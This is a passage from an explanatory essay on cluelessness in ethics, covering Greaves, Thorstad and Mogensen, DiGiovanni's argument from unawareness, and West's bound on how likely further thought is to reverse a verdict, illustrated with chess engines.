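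Less dramatic acts can have the same kind of effect. Anything that changes when people meet can change which children they have, and those children's effects on other people continue for as long as there are people. So the foreseeable results of an act are probably a tiny part of all its results. If whether an act is right depends on all its results, people almost never know which acts are right.

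The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) gives the example of helping an elderly woman across the road. This might hold up traffic and so lead to the birth of a future dictator, but it is just as likely to prevent one. Suppose that helping her is worth 1 in the short run and that the distant effects are equally likely to be worth a million or minus a million. The expected value of helping is still 1. The distant effects will decide whether the act turns out well, but they give no reason not to help her.

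The reply works only if the two chances are equal or very nearly equal. If the bad effect had a 50.0001 per cent chance and the good one a 49.9999 per cent chance, the distant effects would have an expected value of −2, which would outweigh the good deed.

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cases, such as helping the woman, no evidence suggests that the distant effects favour one option over the other, so it seems reasonable to treat them as balanced. In complex cases, people have evidence on both sides but don't know how to weigh it. One of her examples is whether to pay for bed nets that protect people from malaria. The nets save lives, but they also affect the size of the population, which has further effects that could be good or bad. Thorstad and Mogensen note that Greaves finds complex cluelessness in everyday decisions too,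 such as whether to give up caffeine. They think it would be a striking coincidence if the considerations balanced exactly in all these cases.

### Asking how to decide instead

Thorstad and Mogensen consider the view that an option's expected value usually comes mostly from its effects on the distant future. They ask how anyone who accepts this can decide when to get up in the morning. Getting up early might make a writer more productive, and her work might influence people for centuries. If she tries to consider such effects, she may never finish deliberating, and she seems to have no idea whether getting up early is better.

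They reject several solutions. Gathering more evidence is itself an act with unknown distant effects. If she gives everything an exact probability, her choice may depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe while staying in bed has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance. People can't judge such tiny differences. She could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but she doesn't know where to set it or whether these chances fall below it.

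She could also use a set of probability assignments instead of one. If an act is permissible whenever at least one assignment favours it, almost anything is permissible, including spending the day poisoning pigeons. Requiring every assignment to favour the act would rule out almost everything.

Thorstad and Mogensen therefore return to Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. They think it is often clear how people should decide, even when it is unclear what they should do:

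| Decision | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Giving away a billion dollars | Gather a lot of evidence and model the long-term effects of projects aimed at the distant future |
| Giving away $500 | Leave it to a larger organisation if possible; otherwise use a much simpler model |
| When to get up | Choose quickly by the short-term effects |

They give two main reasons for using simpler methods when less is at stake. One is the cost of thinking. The other is that a method can make better predictions by ignoring information. A statistical model's expected error, measured in squares, has three parts:

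expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change when someone fits the model to different data. Suppose a simple model of how many miles a car will last has a bias of 10 and a variance of 100. Adding the driver's weight and other barely relevant facts might reduce the bias to 9 but raise the variance to 180. The error, leaving out the irreducible part, is the squared bias plus the variance, so it would rise from 200 to 261. Jiang's short planning horizons worked for much the same reason.

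Thinking takes time and effort, which is a good reason not to spend the morning modelling how getting up early will affect the twenty-fourth century. The argument from prediction error is weaker here. A statistician can test the larger model on cars that have already broken down and find that it does worse, but nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early. Thorstad and Mogensen count this as a reason to distrust long-term models. But it also means that nobody can measure the bias of a rule that ignores long-term effects. If those effects make up most of the value, the bias could be enormous.

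They also deny that a way of deciding is rational if and only if it would be rational to choose it. In an example they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The threats would stop working if the man could make himself unable to respond rationally to anything, so it would be rational for him to do that, even though he would then decide irrationally. If they are right, their three verdicts could be correct even if nobody can compare the total results of using each method. But then the main reason to accept the verdicts is that they seem plausible, which doesn't show that people who follow them make the world better.

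### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presses this objection. He is writing for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. By "unawareness" he means that many possible consequences of an act have occurred to us only vaguely, or not at all. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer A to B because of their total consequences, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
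2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or the same.
3. When it comes to total consequences, our understanding of every pair of acts is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another because of their total consequences. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

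To illustrate Premise 2 with numbers, suppose the villagers know that deepening their well would bring them a benefit of 40 but leave their neighbours with less water. The harm could be a slightly lower pond, a loss of 20, or a failed harvest, a loss of 100. If the lower pond has a probability of 0.8, the project is worth 40 − 36 = 4. If the failed harvest has a probability of 0.8, it is worth 40 − 84 = −44. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, would keep both values if nothing favoured one set of probabilities over the other. On his rule, one act is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable assignment, so neither deepening the well nor leaving it alone is better. Raising the project's benefit by 5 wouldn't change this, just as $1,000 didn't settle the choice between law and philosophy. The career case differs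 in that the gap was in ranking the outcomes rather than predicting them.

The villagers could narrow the range with a survey, but DiGiovanni thinks the range stays wide for the whole future. Splitting the possibilities into finer categories doesn't help enough, because 20 yes-or-no questions produce more than a million categories, and each is still vague. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of, and the ones people have thought of are a biased sample, since people notice what interests them and what their friends talk about. Nobody knows which way the sample leans overall, but he argues that this is no reason to treat it as unbiased.

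One objection is that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose A. He differs here from Hammond, who infers an agent's preferences from what she would choose. Because the agent always chooses something, any two of her options are comparable by definition, and she can put a single number on every cut. DiGiovanni could accept Hammond's theorem and still say that the number is arbitrary.

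Another objection is that people who can't compare their options may make a series of trades that leaves them worse off, like the lawyer who ended up $1,000 poorer. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes a person should decide at each stage without considering her earlier choices. He finds that assumption much less plausible than premise 1.

Which premise someone rejects also affects what she should do. If she thinks she may set aside the effects she is clueless about, she should probably concentrate on helping people in the near future. If she thinks she should make a best guess about the total effect, she has to look for as many strange and distant considerations as she can.

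### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026) argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that much of the problem is a lack of computation. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Then a friend points out that a campaign against beef could increase the number of days animals spend on such farms. This may change her mind about the campaign, although she has learned no new fact. A logically omniscient agent would already have drawn the conclusion from the same facts.

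West then asks how likely it is that further thought would reverse a verdict. Let v be the present estimate of how much better A is than B. As the agent goes on thinking, her estimate moves. He assumes that she can't predict the direction of these moves, because if she could, she should already have changed her estimate. Let R be the expected total of the squares of all the moves still to come. This equals the variance of her final verdict around v, and a standard result called Cantelli's inequality then gives

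P(reversal) ≤ R / (R + v²)

Suppose, for example, that three considerations remain, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 1. Then R = 3. If v = 2, the chance of a reversal is at most 3/7, or 43 per cent. The real chance is 12.5 per cent, because all three would have to lower the estimate. The bound is well above the real chance, but calculating it requires no further information about how the moves are distributed.

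For the bound to be useful, R has to become small. West argues that it usually does, because people tend to think of the most important considerations first, at least by their own standards. Someone choosing between two research projects starts with how useful the results would be and only much later gets to which project her friend Bob would find cooler. Suppose the typical size of the moves halves each time, starting at 8, and v stands at 4:

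| Considerations weighed so far | R | Chance of reversal is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 8% |

If the moves never get smaller, R is infinite and the bound is useless. West admits this, and says that someone who discovers a dramatic new consideration every day can't put an upper limit on how confused she may be.

West and DiGiovanni disagree about whether the important considerations are discovered first. DiGiovanni cites past discoveries that made a good plan look bad as evidence that there will be more. West thinks the most convincing of these cases involved facts that nobody knew at the time, so more thought would not have helped.

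West's calculation also requires exact values for v and R, but DiGiovanni's premise 2 denies that people have grounds for such values. If the villagers can say only that v lies between −44 and 4, they don't yet have a verdict that further thought could reverse. So the calculation can't refute premise 2, but it does show how someone who rejects that premise could decide when to stop thinking.

It also covers only uncertainty that comes from a lack of computation. The sailors who died could have thought about their charts for years without deducing that there were Sirens. West accepts that a great deal of uncertainty about facts may remain after all the thinking is done, but he considers ordinary probabilities better suited to that kind of uncertainty.

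### What could take the place of finished games?

West uses chess to show that his method can work in practice. He says Stockfish searches for longer when its top-ranked move has changed often during the search. In his example, the top-ranked move changes at the sixteenth round of search and again at the eighteenth, and the program stops at the twentieth because the move has stayed the same since then.

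A stable estimate can still be wrong, as when a chess program misjudges a fortress at every depth it can reach. A rule that stops the search when the estimate settles would accept this wrong estimate. Programmers find such mistakes because they can see how games end, and they can then improve the evaluation.

Pedro Afonso made a related objection in the discussion under West's essay. He quoted Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni's essay *Winning isn't enough*, which argues that a heuristic's past success is a reason to trust it on a new problem only if similar mechanisms are at work there. Chess programs usually meet this condition because they learned from huge numbers of similar games. Programs can fail badly when they don't meet it, as KataGo did at Go. West replied that his inequality holds for any distribution, but he agreed that estimates of R depend on the distribution. He would like to see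 how much changing the settings of a program's stopping rule hurts its play. If only finely tuned settings worked, he says, the comparison with chess would be weaker, since people presumably have no such tuning for doing good.

People could judge choices with distant effects by their early results. A charity that hands out bed nets can count how many children survive and learn which nets work, but not how a larger population will affect the next few centuries. To learn whether early results are a good guide to the total effect, someone would need cases in which the total was known. No such cases exist because history has happened only once, whereas a programmer can replay the same game position a thousand times with different moves.

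Gregory Lewis argues that people forecast difficult political events better than chance, so their similar guesses about which acts do more good should also be better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. He trusts intuition in everyday matters, where people understand how things work and have often succeeded before, but he thinks they lack both that understanding and that record of success when they judge an act's total consequences.

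*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a 2026 essay, points out that premise 1 lets people reach the idealised verdict without listing the consequences, if they have other evidence of what a better-informed judge would say. A heuristic with a good record could be such evidence, but only if the record came from sufficiently similar problems.

DiGiovanni suggests that researchers could test part of this by comparing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations rarely, sometimes or often, to see which methods still work as such discoveries become more common. The comparison could include only fields where somebody already knows how the forecasts turned out.
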